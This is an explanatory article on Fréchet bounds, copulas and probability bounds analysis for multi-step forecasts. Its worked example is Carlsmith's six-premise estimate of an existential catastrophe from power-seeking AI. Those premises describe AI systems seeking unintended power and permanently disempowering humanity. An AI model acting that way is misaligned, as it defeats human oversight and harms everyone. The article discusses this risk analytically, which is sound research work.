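# Fréchet bounds and probability bounds analysis when the dependence between events is unknown

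## What does it mean not to know how the steps of a forecast depend on each other?

Fréchet bounds, named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, are the lowest and highest probabilities that a combination of events can have when one knows only the probability of each event on its own. Probability bounds analysis is a family of methods that extends this idea to longer calculations, where an analyst may know the inputs only as ranges and may not know how the parts of a system affect one another. Both are relevant to forecasts with many steps, because forecasters usually multiply the probabilities of the steps, which is correct only if the steps are independent, and they often leave that assumption unstated.

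For example, a commuter's diary covers 100 working days, with rain on 40 of them and a late bus on 30. Rain and a late bus are events, meaning that each either happens or does not on a given day. The marginal probability of an event is its probability with nothing assumed about the other events. Here it is 40% for rain and 30% for a late bus.

Suppose it rains and the bus is late on 24 of the 100 days. The event that several events all happen is their conjunction, and its probability, here 24%, is also called the joint probability. The event that at least one of them happens is their disjunction. Here it covers 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 days, because adding 40 and 30 counts the 24 shared days twice. A conditional probability is the probability of an event given that other stated events have happened. The bus was late on 24 of the 40 rainy days, so the probability of a late bus given rain is 24/40,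 or 60%, twice its marginal probability of 30%.

Two events are independent when the probability that both occur equals the product of their marginal probabilities. For rain and late buses, that product is 0.40 × 0.30, or 12%, which is half the frequency recorded in the diary. The two events tend to occur on the same days because rain slows traffic.

If the commuter loses the diary and remembers only the two totals, 40 rainy days and 30 late buses, the number of rainy days with a late bus could be 24, 12, or many other numbers. Not knowing the dependence between events means knowing how often each one happens but not how often they happen together.

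### The chain rule

Add a third event. On 12 of the 24 days with both rain and a late bus, the commuter missed the morning meeting. Writing A for rain, B for the late bus and C for the missed meeting, the chain rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

With the diary's numbers, this is 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.12. Writing the product as counts, 40/100 × 24/40 × 12/24, shows why the rule works. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving 12/100, the share of days on which all three things happened. The cancellation doesn't require the events to be independent, so the rule holds however their causes are related. It extends to any number of steps, provided that each new probability is conditional on all the steps before it.

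Marginal probabilities do not cancel in this way. If the commuter missed the meeting on 15 days in all, the three marginals are 40%, 30% and 15%. Their product is 1.8%, less than a sixth of the true figure.

So unknown dependence is not a problem for a forecaster who has the probability of each step conditional on all the earlier ones. These probabilities already account for the dependence, and their product is exactly the probability that every step happens. (The first step has no predecessors, so its marginal probability is enough.) If the probabilities are bad guesses, the result may be wrong, but multiplying them is still the correct method. Fréchet bounds are useful when some of the later probabilities are marginal, or when nobody can say whether they are marginal or conditional.

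### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a well-known forecast of this form. It concerns an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, caused by AI systems that seek power nobody intended them to have. The forecast is a chain, a list of steps that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur by that route. Carlsmith stated each step as a premise and gave it a credence, a number for how strongly he believed it. He marked every premise after the first as conditional on all the earlier ones. The last column below shows the running product of the credences.

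| Premise, by 2070 | Takes as true | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would involve | – | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 1 | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 1–2 | 40% | 20.8% |
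| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 1–3 | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 1–4 | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and asked readers to treat it as tentative. Using low-end and high-end probabilities for the premises, he got products from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because this kind of catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for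 such scenarios.

These credences date from 2021. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the six credences unchanged, so their product no longer matched his view. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a November 2025 post, he put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. That estimate has no 2070 deadline or list of premises, so it is a poor guide to how he would fill in the table now. The 2021 credences are still a useful example because they are complete and carefully labeled.

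### Are the credences really conditional?

Carlsmith states his probabilities as conditional, and at several points he visibly did the conditioning. He explained the 65% for premise 4 by saying that once he assumed premises 2 and 3, the probability of serious failures after deployment "goes up a lot". In an even clearer case in the appendix, he compressed the argument to three premises, dropping the one about incentives, and lowered his credence in the difficulty of alignment (premise 3 in the table) from 40% to 35% because he was no longer taking strong incentives for granted.

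From those two figures we can work out a third that Carlsmith did not state, his credence in premise 3 without strong incentives. If strong incentives have an 80% chance, and premise 3 has a 40% chance when they exist, those cases contribute 0.80 × 0.40 = 32 of the 35 percentage points. The other 3 points must come from the 20% of cases without strong incentives, so premise 3 has a probability of 3/20, or 15%, in those cases. The 15% is not very reliable because it comes from rough, rounded numbers, but Carlsmith plainly did not treat premises 2 and 3 as independent.

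People may not be able to condition properly on five imagined events. Carlsmith listed this among the dangers of his method: people may find it hard to imagine updating on the earlier premises, which then get "treated as less correlated than they are". In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, because he had to pass six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at about 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He thought Silver had probably pictured the late stages as they looked in 2015, with a weak candidate, instead of picturing a world in which that candidate had already won four times. Arbital's *Multiple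 stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the same idea, stresses that knowing the rule doesn't protect people from the error, since they update much less on a hypothetical surprise than on a real one.

One nomination race is weak evidence for a general bias, and Yudkowsky's advice to abandon the method goes well beyond what it supports. Carlsmith pointed out in his own defense that reducing an argument to very few premises can hide how many things have to go right. But it seems hard to deny the narrower claim that a figure labeled "given steps 1 to 4" may lie somewhere between the conditional probability and the marginal one.

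Readers of a forecast are less able than its author to tell how its steps depend on each other. Yudkowsky's post used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work as an especially bad example. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier, and conceded that his write-up had not made this clear enough. Even a critic who read the page closely had mistaken conditional probabilities for unconditional ones. A commenter also doubted that the conditioning could have gone far enough. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to and including the years in storage. If it did, that would likely be because cryonics had become a large and successful field, and most of the later obstacles would then be smaller too. To allow for this, Kaufman would have had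 to revisit some thirty probabilities one by one.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put Carlsmith's premises to superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (October 2023) reports their median answers for the six premises as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. Their overall probability that all six were true was 1%, about five times as high. A gap in this direction would result if the forecasters didn't fully condition each answer on the earlier premises being true, and the survey included a question about that possibility.

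But the gap does not prove it, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products even when every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose one person gives two steps probabilities of 90% and 40%, a second gives 40% and 90%, and a third gives 40% and 40%. The median for each step is 40%, so the medians multiply to 16%, but the median of the three people's own products is 36%. Carlsmith wrote that the exercise had moved him somewhat but not heavily toward the lower numbers.

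### The premises without their conditions

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) restated the six premises from Carlsmith's *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, a condensed treatment published in 2025 that keeps the 2070 date and the conditional form. Thorstad gave each premise a name, such as Incentives or Disempowerment, and noted that he was treating them all as unconditional claims, whereas Carlsmith had made each conditional on the ones before.

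This is not a problem for Thorstad's purpose, because he does not calculate a probability from the six unconditional claims. If all six are true, the catastrophe follows, and one can dispute any of them without assigning it a probability. Thorstad targets instrumental convergence, roughly the idea that agents with very different goals will all find power useful and therefore pursue it. He argues that its defenders have not established it in a form strong enough to support the premises on alignment and power-seeking.

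A credence in an unconditional claim is a marginal probability, and multiplying marginal probabilities is justified only if one assumes the claims are independent. That is a strange assumption for these premises, because misaligned systems cannot disempower humanity by 2070 if nobody has built any. Suppose we read the claims strictly, so that each can be true only if all the earlier ones are, and keep Carlsmith's beliefs otherwise unchanged. The marginal probabilities of the six claims are then the figures in the last column of the table, from 65% down to 5.1%. The probability that all six are true is still 5.1%, because the last claim can be true only if the other five are. But the product of the six marginals is about 0.0026%, or one in 38,000, because the multiplication counts the doubt about whether anyone can build the systems six times, the doubt about incentives five times, and so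 on.

Someone might also mistakenly treat Carlsmith's original 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% as probabilities of the unconditional claims and multiply them. The result is again about 5%, but it now depends entirely on assuming that the claims are independent. Without that assumption, the same six percentages allow any joint probability from zero to 40%.

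## What do two separate probabilities say about both events, or either, happening?

The commuter who remembers only that 40 of 100 days were rainy and 30 had a late bus can still work out limits on how many days had both. At most 30 did, because only 30 days had a late bus. There may have been none, because the late buses could all have come on the 60 dry days. So the probability of the conjunction (rain and a late bus) is between 0 and 30%. The probability of the disjunction (rain, a late bus or both) is at least 40%, if every late bus came on a rainy day, and at most 40% + 30% = 70%, if none did.

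For any two events A and B with marginal probabilities a and b, the Fréchet bounds are

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b),

where max means the larger of two numbers and min the smaller.

The lower bound on the conjunction is above zero only when a and b add up to more than 1. Carlsmith gives his first premise a probability of 65% and his second a probability of 80% conditional on the first, so the probability that both are true is 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%. If the 80% were a marginal probability instead, we could say only that the probability of both is at least 65 + 80 − 100 = 45% and at most 65%.

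### Proving the bounds

The upper bound on the conjunction follows from the commuter's argument. Whenever A and B both happen, A happens, so P(A and B) can't exceed a. For the same reason, it can't exceed b.

The lower bound follows from the formula P(A or B) = a + b − P(A and B), which subtracts P(A and B) because a + b counts the shared cases twice. No probability is greater than 1, so a + b − P(A and B) ≤ 1, which rearranges to P(A and B) ≥ a + b − 1. When a + b − 1 is negative, zero is the better bound, because no probability is less than zero. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives essentially this proof.

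The bounds on the probability of the disjunction come from the same equation. The lower bound occurs when the overlap is as large as possible, min(a, b), and equals a + b − min(a, b), which simplifies to max(a, b). The upper bound occurs when the overlap is as small as possible, and equals a + b, or 1 if a + b is greater than 1.

The intervals for the conjunction and the disjunction always have the same width, because raising the probability of the conjunction lowers that of the disjunction by the same amount. *Fréchet Inequalities* (Mueller and Pearl, 2019) plots this width for every pair of marginal probabilities. The width is greatest when both events have a probability of 50%, where the probability of the conjunction can be anywhere from 0% to 50%, and it shrinks towards zero as either event's probability nears 0% or 100%. For example, if 90% of someone's friends like math and 30% like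 chocolate, between 20% and 30% like both.

So far this shows that the probability can't lie outside the limits, but some values inside them might still be impossible. *The Frechet Probability Bounds*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, has a picture that can also settle this. Choose a point at random on a line of length 1. Let A be the event that the point lands in a segment of length a at the left end of the line, and B the event that it lands in another segment, of length b. The probability of each event is the length of its segment, and the probability of both is the length of the overlap.

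If the B segment also starts at the left end, the shorter segment lies inside the longer one and the overlap is min(a, b). If B then slides to the right end of the line, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, it covers 0.3 to 1 and overlaps A between 0.3 and 0.5. That overlap of 0.2 is a + b − 1. If a + b were less than 1, the overlap would shrink to zero before B reached the right end.

The overlap changes continuously as B moves, so it takes every value between the two limits, including the product ab that independence would give. The segments keep the same lengths, so the marginal probabilities don't change. Any narrower bounds would rule out a case that these probabilities allow, so the Fréchet bounds are best possible.

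### Perfect and opposite dependence

To illustrate the bounds, Ferson and colleagues draw events A and B, with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, as two shapes inside a square of area 1. The shapes can move and change form, but their areas are fixed. They overlap most under perfect dependence, where B lies wholly inside A, and least under opposite dependence.

| Arrangement | Both A and B | At least one | A, given that B happens |
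|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite dependence | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Independence | 0.0638 | 0.4462 | 0.29 |
| Perfect dependence | 0.22 | 0.29 | 1 |

If two events have probabilities 0.22 and 0.29 and their dependence is unknown, the probability that both happen is between 0 and 0.22, and the probability that at least one happens is between 0.29 and 0.51. Assuming independence does not give the midpoint of either interval. For both events happening, the upper limit is about three and a half times the value under independence.

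With rare events the imbalance is much greater. Ferson and colleagues also use probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, for which the conjunction lies between 0 and 0.001 and the disjunction between 0.002 and 0.003. If the events are independent, the conjunction has a probability of 0.000002, so its upper limit is 500 times as high. The upper limit for the disjunction is only one and a half times the lower one, and with two events it can never be more than twice as high. Not knowing the dependence therefore matters little to an engineer who asks whether either of two rare failures will happen, but it may matter a great deal to one who relies on them not happening together.

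Under perfect dependence, the more likely event can still happen without the other. In the example, B never happens without A, but A happens without B with a probability of 0.07. One event also doesn't have to cause the other. Ferson and colleagues give the example of components that come from a single vendor, share a history of inspection and repair, or are caught in the same fire. The failures of such components may be closer to perfectly dependent than to independent.

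Opposite dependence is the same as mutual exclusion, which means that two events can't both happen, only when the events' probabilities add up to no more than 1. In the table, 0.29 and 0.22 add up to less than 1, so the two shapes don't have to overlap. But events with probabilities of 65% and 80% must happen together at least 45% of the time, so they can be oppositely dependent but not mutually exclusive. Calling two events mutually exclusive is therefore a claim about their probabilities as well as their dependence. When the probabilities add up to more than 1, opposite dependence means that at least one of the events always happens.

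Real systems can also tend toward opposite dependence. Suppose one of two backup safety systems always responds first to a certain kind of trigger, and each use wears it down. The worn system is more likely to fail while the other stays in good condition, so Ferson and colleagues suggest that opposite dependence might describe their joint failure better than independence does. However, they mostly see the two extremes as bounds for cases where an analyst knows nothing about the dependence.

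### When no record could show the overlap

The commuter could find the missing number by keeping another diary. Mueller and Pearl describe a case where better records of the same kind would not help. In their imagined randomized trial, 90% of patients die and 10% recover in both the treated and untreated groups, so the treatment seems to do nothing.

A patient might have a 90% probability of dying if treated and a 10% probability of surviving if untreated. Both events are true of anyone whom the treatment would kill, and the Fréchet bounds put the share of such patients between 0 and 10%. If the share is 0, the treatment changes no one's outcome. If it is 10%, the treatment kills a tenth of the patients and saves a different tenth, and these effects cancel out in the overall death rate, which is 90% with or without treatment.

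A larger trial of the same design would not decide between these possibilities, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Mueller and Pearl note that combining experimental data with observational data, meaning records of people who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment, can give narrower bounds than the trial alone.

### The correlation of two events

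People often describe dependence with a correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Events are not quantities, but one can turn them into quantities by scoring each event 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't. This score is the event's indicator. Ferson and colleagues, following a 1995 proposal by Lucas, take the correlation of two events to be the correlation of their indicators:

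r = (P(A and B) − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

The numerator is the amount by which the overlap exceeds its value under independence, so r is zero when the events are independent. The denominator depends only on the marginal probabilities and is about 0.188 when they are 0.29 and 0.22.

An analyst who chooses a correlation and calculates the overlap from it can get an impossible result. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.0638 + 0.2 × 0.188, or about 0.101, which is a possible value. But a correlation of −1 gives 0.0638 − 0.188 = −0.124, a negative probability, and a correlation of +1 gives about 0.252, which is more than the probability of B.

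The formula is correct, but it is a mistake to assume that the two events can have any correlation from −1 to +1. Putting the Fréchet limits of 0 and 0.22 into the formula shows that their correlation must lie between −0.339 and 0.831. Ferson and colleagues demonstrate this with two columns of 1,000 numbers, one containing 290 ones and the other 220, with the rest zeros. Sorting both columns in the same order gives a correlation of 0.831, and sorting them in opposite orders gives −0.339. No other arrangement gives a correlation outside this range. For events that are neither certain nor impossible, a correlation of +1 requires equal probabilities, and a correlation of −1 requires probabilities that add up to 1.

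Correlations are misleading for rare events. With probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the lowest possible correlation is about −0.0014, so two events that can never happen together would look almost uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.1, which sounds weak, gives a joint probability of about 0.00014, roughly 70 times the product of the two probabilities.

Other definitions of correlation avoid the restricted range. Ferson and colleagues describe one, based on a formula by Frank, that can take any value from −1 to +1 whatever the marginal probabilities. With it, a correlation of 0.2 between their two events gives an overlap of 0.0695 instead of 0.101. Even when the marginal probabilities are known, a forecaster's reported "correlation of 0.2" between two steps therefore does not determine how likely they are to happen together unless the forecaster also specifies the definition used.

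### From Boole to Fréchet

The English logician George Boole published the limits for two events both happening in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854). Mueller and Pearl recount that Boole worked with counts, much as the commuter does. His "major limit" on the number of things with both properties was the smaller of the two separate counts. His "minor limit" was the sum of the two counts minus the total number of things. Dividing these limits by the total gives the bounds on P(A and B).

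Boole credited the minor limit to the logician Augustus De Morgan, who gave the example that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some must have both. Mueller and Pearl trace the example to a paper De Morgan published in 1859, but it must be older if Boole was already citing it in 1854. A more likely source is De Morgan's *Formal Logic* (1847), which the old textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* lists with Boole's book as a classical work on the subject.

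The rule for the minor limit appeared even earlier, in an unfinished manuscript on logic that Charles Stanhope, a British politician and inventor, wrote between 1800 and 1815. For example, if three fifths of a set of pictures hang on the north side of a room and four fifths are portraits, at least two fifths are portraits on the north side. Stanhope also built the Demonstrator, a device that carried out the sliding proof physically. A pane of red glass slid across a gray slide, and the length of the dark red overlap gave the answer.

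According to Mueller and Pearl, one reason Fréchet gets credit for these bounds is that he treated disjunctions as well as conjunctions, and showed that no narrower bounds are possible when one knows only the marginal probabilities. He did this in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935). Without that proof, an analyst facing a wide interval might suspect that a better formula would narrow it.

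### What Hoeffding added

These results all concern events, but the statistician Wassily Hoeffding studied quantities, such as the depth of rain on a given day and the bus's delay. Statisticians usually describe a quantity X by its cumulative distribution function, F(x), which is the probability that X is at most x. G(y) is the same function for a second quantity Y. The joint distribution function H(x, y) is the probability that X is at most x and Y is at most y.

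Once x and y are fixed, "X is at most x" and "Y is at most y" are two ordinary events, so the bounds apply to them:

max(0, F(x) + G(y) − 1) ≤ H(x, y) ≤ min(F(x), G(y)).

For example, if 80 of 100 days had at most 5 millimeters of rain and 90 had a delay of at most 10 minutes, then at least 70 and at most 80 days had both. The inequality gives bounds like these for every pair of thresholds.

Hoeffding used these limits to find out how strongly two quantities can be correlated. According to Cuadras (2006), in *The importance of being the upper bound in the bivariate family*, Hoeffding proved in 1940 that the covariance of X and Y, which is the top of the fraction in a correlation, equals

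∬ (H(x, y) − F(x)G(y)) dx dy.

For each pair of thresholds, the bracket is the joint probability minus its value under independence, the same difference as P(A and B) − ab, and the formula adds up these differences over all pairs. The total is greatest when H is at its upper limit everywhere and least when it is at its lower limit everywhere, so the marginal distributions alone determine the highest and lowest possible correlation. The range from −0.339 to 0.831 for two events is a simple case, but correlations between continuous quantities can be restricted too. Cuadras calculates that a quantity spread evenly over an interval and one with an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, can have a correlation of at most about 0.87.

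Hoeffding also argued that a good measure of dependence should stay the same when the scale changes, for instance from rainfall to its logarithm. Such a change alters the ordinary correlation, even though the days keep the same order from driest to wettest. Replacing each value with its rank, the share of days with a value no higher, removes the effect of scale.

The inequality for distribution functions is usually called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Durante and Sempi (2009), in *Copula Theory*, credit Fréchet with first stating the inequality in its present form, and Hoeffding with an earlier version for quantities rescaled to run from −1/2 to 1/2. Cuadras dates Fréchet's proof to 1951.

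### Copulas

In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar gave the name "copula" to the function that remains once ranks have replaced the original values. Durante and Sempi quote him recalling that he borrowed the term from grammar, where it means a word that links a subject to a predicate. A copula C(u, v) is the joint distribution function of two quantities that are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the diary, C(0.8, 0.9) is the share of days that were among both the 80% with the least rain and the 90% with the shortest delays.

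Sklar's theorem states that any joint distribution function H can be written as H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y)), where C is a copula. The marginal distributions F and G describe each quantity on its own, and C describes only how the quantities depend on each other. Conversely, any copula combined with any two marginal distributions gives a valid joint distribution.

Writing u for F(x) and v for G(y) turns the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds into a statement about every copula:

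max(u + v − 1, 0) ≤ C(u, v) ≤ min(u, v).

*Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) derives the lower bound by treating "the first rank is at most u" and "the second rank is at most v" as events, as in the proof for rain and late buses.

Independence is the copula uv. The two limits are themselves copulas, as Nelsen points out in *Properties and applications of copulas*, so a single pair of quantities can reach the upper limit, or the lower one, at every pair of thresholds at once. The upper limit extends perfect dependence to quantities: the wettest day has the longest delay, the second wettest has the second longest, and so on. Under the lower limit, the wettest day has the shortest delay. Bounding the sum of two such quantities takes a further step, which is part of probability bounds analysis.

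When the probabilities of two events are known, a single number, the probability that both happen, completely describes their dependence. Describing the dependence between two quantities takes a whole function, called a copula. Nelsen reports a theorem by Mikusiński and colleagues that two quantities can each determine the other exactly and still have a copula arbitrarily close to uv, the copula for independence. In practice, no experiment could distinguish such a pair from an independent one.

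## What happens to the limits as steps are added?

Most forecasts have more than two steps. If n events have the marginal probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and Σp is the sum of these probabilities, the Fréchet bounds are

max(0, Σp − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n events) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one event) ≤ min(1, Σp).

For example, Ferson and colleagues add a third event, with a probability of 0.003, to their pair of events, which have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002. The limits on the probability that all the events happen stay at 0 and 0.001, but the limits on the probability that at least one happens rise to 0.003 and 0.006.

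One can also find the limits for a chain by applying the two-event formula to one new step at a time. The upper limit falls only if the new step is less likely than every earlier one. The lower limit falls by the probability that the new step does not happen, until the limit reaches zero. A chain of five steps at 90% has a lower limit of 50% and an upper limit of 90%. Adding a sixth step at 90% reduces the lower limit to 40% and leaves the upper limit unchanged. Under independence, the probability of the whole chain falls from 59% to 53%.

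### Proving the limits for n events

As with two events, the upper limit for a chain holds because the least likely step happens whenever all the steps happen.

The lower limit comes from Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, because the sum includes every such case at least once. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* applies this inequality to the failures. Step i fails with probability 1 − pᵢ, and the chain breaks if at least one step fails, so

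P(chain breaks) ≤ (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ) = n − Σp.

The probability that every step happens is therefore at least 1 − (n − Σp), which is Σp − (n − 1).

Counting successes gives the same answer. If each of six steps succeeds 90% of the time, an average of 5.4 steps succeed per attempt, whatever the dependence between them. An attempt in which any step fails has at most five successes, so the average can reach 5.4 only if all six steps succeed in at least 40% of attempts.

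The limits for a disjunction are simpler to prove. At least one event happens whenever the most likely one does, so the lower limit is the probability of the most likely event. The upper limit comes directly from Boole's inequality and is the sum of the events' probabilities, capped at 1.

### Arrangements that reach the limits

The line of length 1 from the two-event proof also works for n events. A chain's probability of success reaches its upper limit when every event's segment starts at the left end. The segments are then nested, so their common overlap is the shortest segment. In this arrangement, three steps with success probabilities of 90%, 70% and 40% would all fail in 10% of cases. Only the first would succeed in 20%, only the first two in 30%, and all three in 40%. Nested steps that are equally likely to succeed all succeed together or all fail together.

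Marking the failures on the line instead shows how to reach the lower limit. The first step's failures start at the left end, and each later step's failures start where the previous step's end. If the failures take up less than the whole line, they never overlap, and every step succeeds on the remaining part, whose length is the lower limit, 1 − (n − Σp). If the failures are longer than the line, they run off the right end and continue from the left, as if the line were a circle. At least one step then fails at every point, so the chain never succeeds.

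Mohammed (2026), in *Joint Exclusivity*, gives an insurance example of this construction. A disaster strikes once a year on a random date, and three policies each cover eight months: January to August, September to April, and May to December. Each policy pays with probability two thirds, and any two overlap for four months. But every month falls outside one policy's cover, so all three never pay together.

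Mohammed proves that n events can be arranged so that they never all happen if and only if the sum of their probabilities, Σp, is at most n − 1. Laying the gaps end to end also makes the number of events that happen vary as little as possible. That number is always Σp if Σp is a whole number, and otherwise one of the two whole numbers on either side of it. With six steps at 80% each, Σp is 4.8, so either four or five steps succeed every time, and never all six.

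For disjunctions, the two arrangements have the opposite effects. Nesting the events minimizes the probability that at least one occurs, and laying the events themselves end to end maximizes it. Since some arrangement reaches each limit, the bounds are best possible for any number of events.

A more general method can check this. Hailperin published it in 1965, and Boros describes it in *Polynomially computable sharp probability bounds*. Six events have 2⁶ = 64 combinations of happening and not happening. The method treats the probability of each combination as an unknown, requires the unknowns to agree with the marginal probabilities, and searches for the highest and lowest possible answers. The number of unknowns doubles with each added event. An analyst who knows only the marginal probabilities can use the short formulas instead, however long the chain. If the analyst also has figures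 for the joint probabilities of pairs, even deciding whether all the figures are consistent is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### When the lower limit reaches zero

The lower limit of a chain is above zero only if the steps' failure probabilities add up to less than 1. The table applies this rule to four chains.

| Chain | Sum of failure probabilities | Fréchet bounds | Product (independence) | Upper limit ÷ product |
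|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps at 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| Six steps at 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.26 | 3.1 |
| Ten steps at 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 to 0.90 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 |

Small changes in the steps' probabilities can make a large difference to the lower limit. Lowering each of six steps from 90% to 80% reduces the limit to zero, even though every step is still likely. With ten steps at 90%, the failure probabilities add up to exactly 1, so the lower limit is also zero. A forecaster who is confident about each of those ten steps still cannot rule out, from the marginal probabilities alone, that at least one step always fails.

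If n steps are equally likely, each must have a probability above (n − 1)/n for the lower limit to be positive. That threshold is 83.3% for six steps, 90% for ten and 95% for twenty. Few forecasts of contested events come near these levels. Carlsmith's six figures, read as marginal probabilities, have failure probabilities that add up to 215%, and the lower limit is zero whenever that sum is 100% or more.

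Dividing a forecast into finer steps can make it less informative. Someone might directly estimate that an outcome has a 53% chance. If they instead divide it into six required steps and give each a marginal probability of 90%, the product is also about 53%, but the six figures alone are compatible with any probability from 40% to 90%. The extra detail helps only if it includes information about how the steps depend on each other.

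### Chains and alternative routes

With enough steps, the upper limit for a chain can exceed the product by any factor. If each step has a probability of 50%, the upper limit stays at 50% while the product halves with each new step. At ten steps, the upper limit is 512 times the product.

Disjunctions behave differently. Suppose an outcome can come about by four routes, with probabilities of 5%, 3%, 2% and 1%. The probability that at least one route leads to it is between 5% and 11%. Under independence it is

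1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 10.6%,

so unknown dependence can raise the answer by only 0.4 percentage points. If the same four events were steps of a chain, the product would be 0.00003% and the upper limit 1%, more than 30,000 times as high.

Overlap between events reduces the probability of a disjunction, whereas the probability of a conjunction is the probability of the overlap itself. Independent events that are all rare seldom overlap, so removing the overlap barely raises the probability of a disjunction. The probability of a conjunction of these events is tiny under independence, but if the events are nested, it equals the probability of the least likely event.

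For alternative routes, the lower limit is further than the upper limit from the answer under independence. If the three less likely routes succeed only when the 5% route does, the answer is 5%, less than half the figure under independence. With n routes, the independent answer can be up to n times the lower limit, because it can't exceed the sum of the probabilities, which is at most n times the largest. When routes share an event, as they often do in a fault tree, the answer is likely to be nearer the lower limit than independence would suggest.

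### The correlation gap

How far the upper limit for alternative routes can exceed the independent answer has a simple general solution. Let s be the sum of the routes' probabilities, and let e be the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. For any probability p, 1 − p is at most e^(−p). Multiplying these inequalities together shows that the probability that every independent route fails is at most e^(−s), so

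P(at least one, under independence) ≥ 1 − e^(−s).

The upper limit is s or 1, whichever is smaller. If s is 1 or more, the ratio of the upper limit to the independent answer is at most 1/(1 − e^(−s)), which is greatest when s = 1. If s is less than 1, the ratio is at most s/(1 − e^(−s)). This rises with s, because (1 − e^(−s))/s is the average height of the falling curve e^(−t) between 0 and s. In both cases the ratio can't exceed its value at s = 1, which is

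1/(1 − 1/e) = e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58.

If n routes each have a probability of 1/n, the upper limit is 1 and the probability assuming independence is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The ratio of the upper limit to that probability is 1.33 for two routes, 1.46 for four and 1.54 for ten. It approaches 1.58 as n grows, so no smaller number would bound the ratio in every case. The ratio is far smaller when the routes' probabilities add up to much less than 1, as in the example with 5%, 3%, 2% and 1%, where it is 1.04.

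The same result limits how far a chain's lower limit can fall below its product. A chain breaks if any step fails, so the failures are alternative routes to a break. If the steps are independent, the probability of a break is at least 1 − 1/e times its upper limit. The product therefore exceeds the chain's lower limit by at most 1/e, or about 37 percentage points. For ten steps at 90% each, the difference is 35 points. The ratio of the product to the lower limit has no such bound, because the lower limit can be zero.

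Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009), in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, named a more general ratio the "correlation gap". They consider a planner who knows the probability of each of several demands but not how the demands depend on each other. The gap is the expected cost under the worst possible dependence divided by the expected cost under independence. The planner can assume independence without much risk if the gap is small, but data on the correlations may be worth paying for if it is large. According to *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* (2016), Calinescu and colleagues proved the e/(e − 1) bound in 2007, and Agrawal, Ding and colleagues later rediscovered it.

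The bound holds for any cost that never falls when another event happens and that has diminishing returns, or is submodular. This means that each further event adds no more to the cost than it would have added if fewer events had happened. The probability of at least one event qualifies because the first event raises the cost from zero to one and later events add nothing. For a conjunction, the cost stays at zero until the last event happens. Costs with increasing returns are called supermodular, and Agrawal and colleagues show that the nested arrangement is always the worst case for them.

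They also give an example in which the gap grows exponentially with the number of customers. In the ten-customer case, each customer has a 50% chance of requesting one unit of supply. Nine units of capacity cost 9 in advance and ten cost 12, but each missing unit costs 1,024 later. If the requests are independent, the probability that all ten customers request a unit is 1/1,024, so a planner who buys nine units expects to pay 9 + 1 = 10, which is less than 12. But if all ten customers request a unit half the time and none do otherwise, the expected cost of buying nine units is 9 + 512 = 521.

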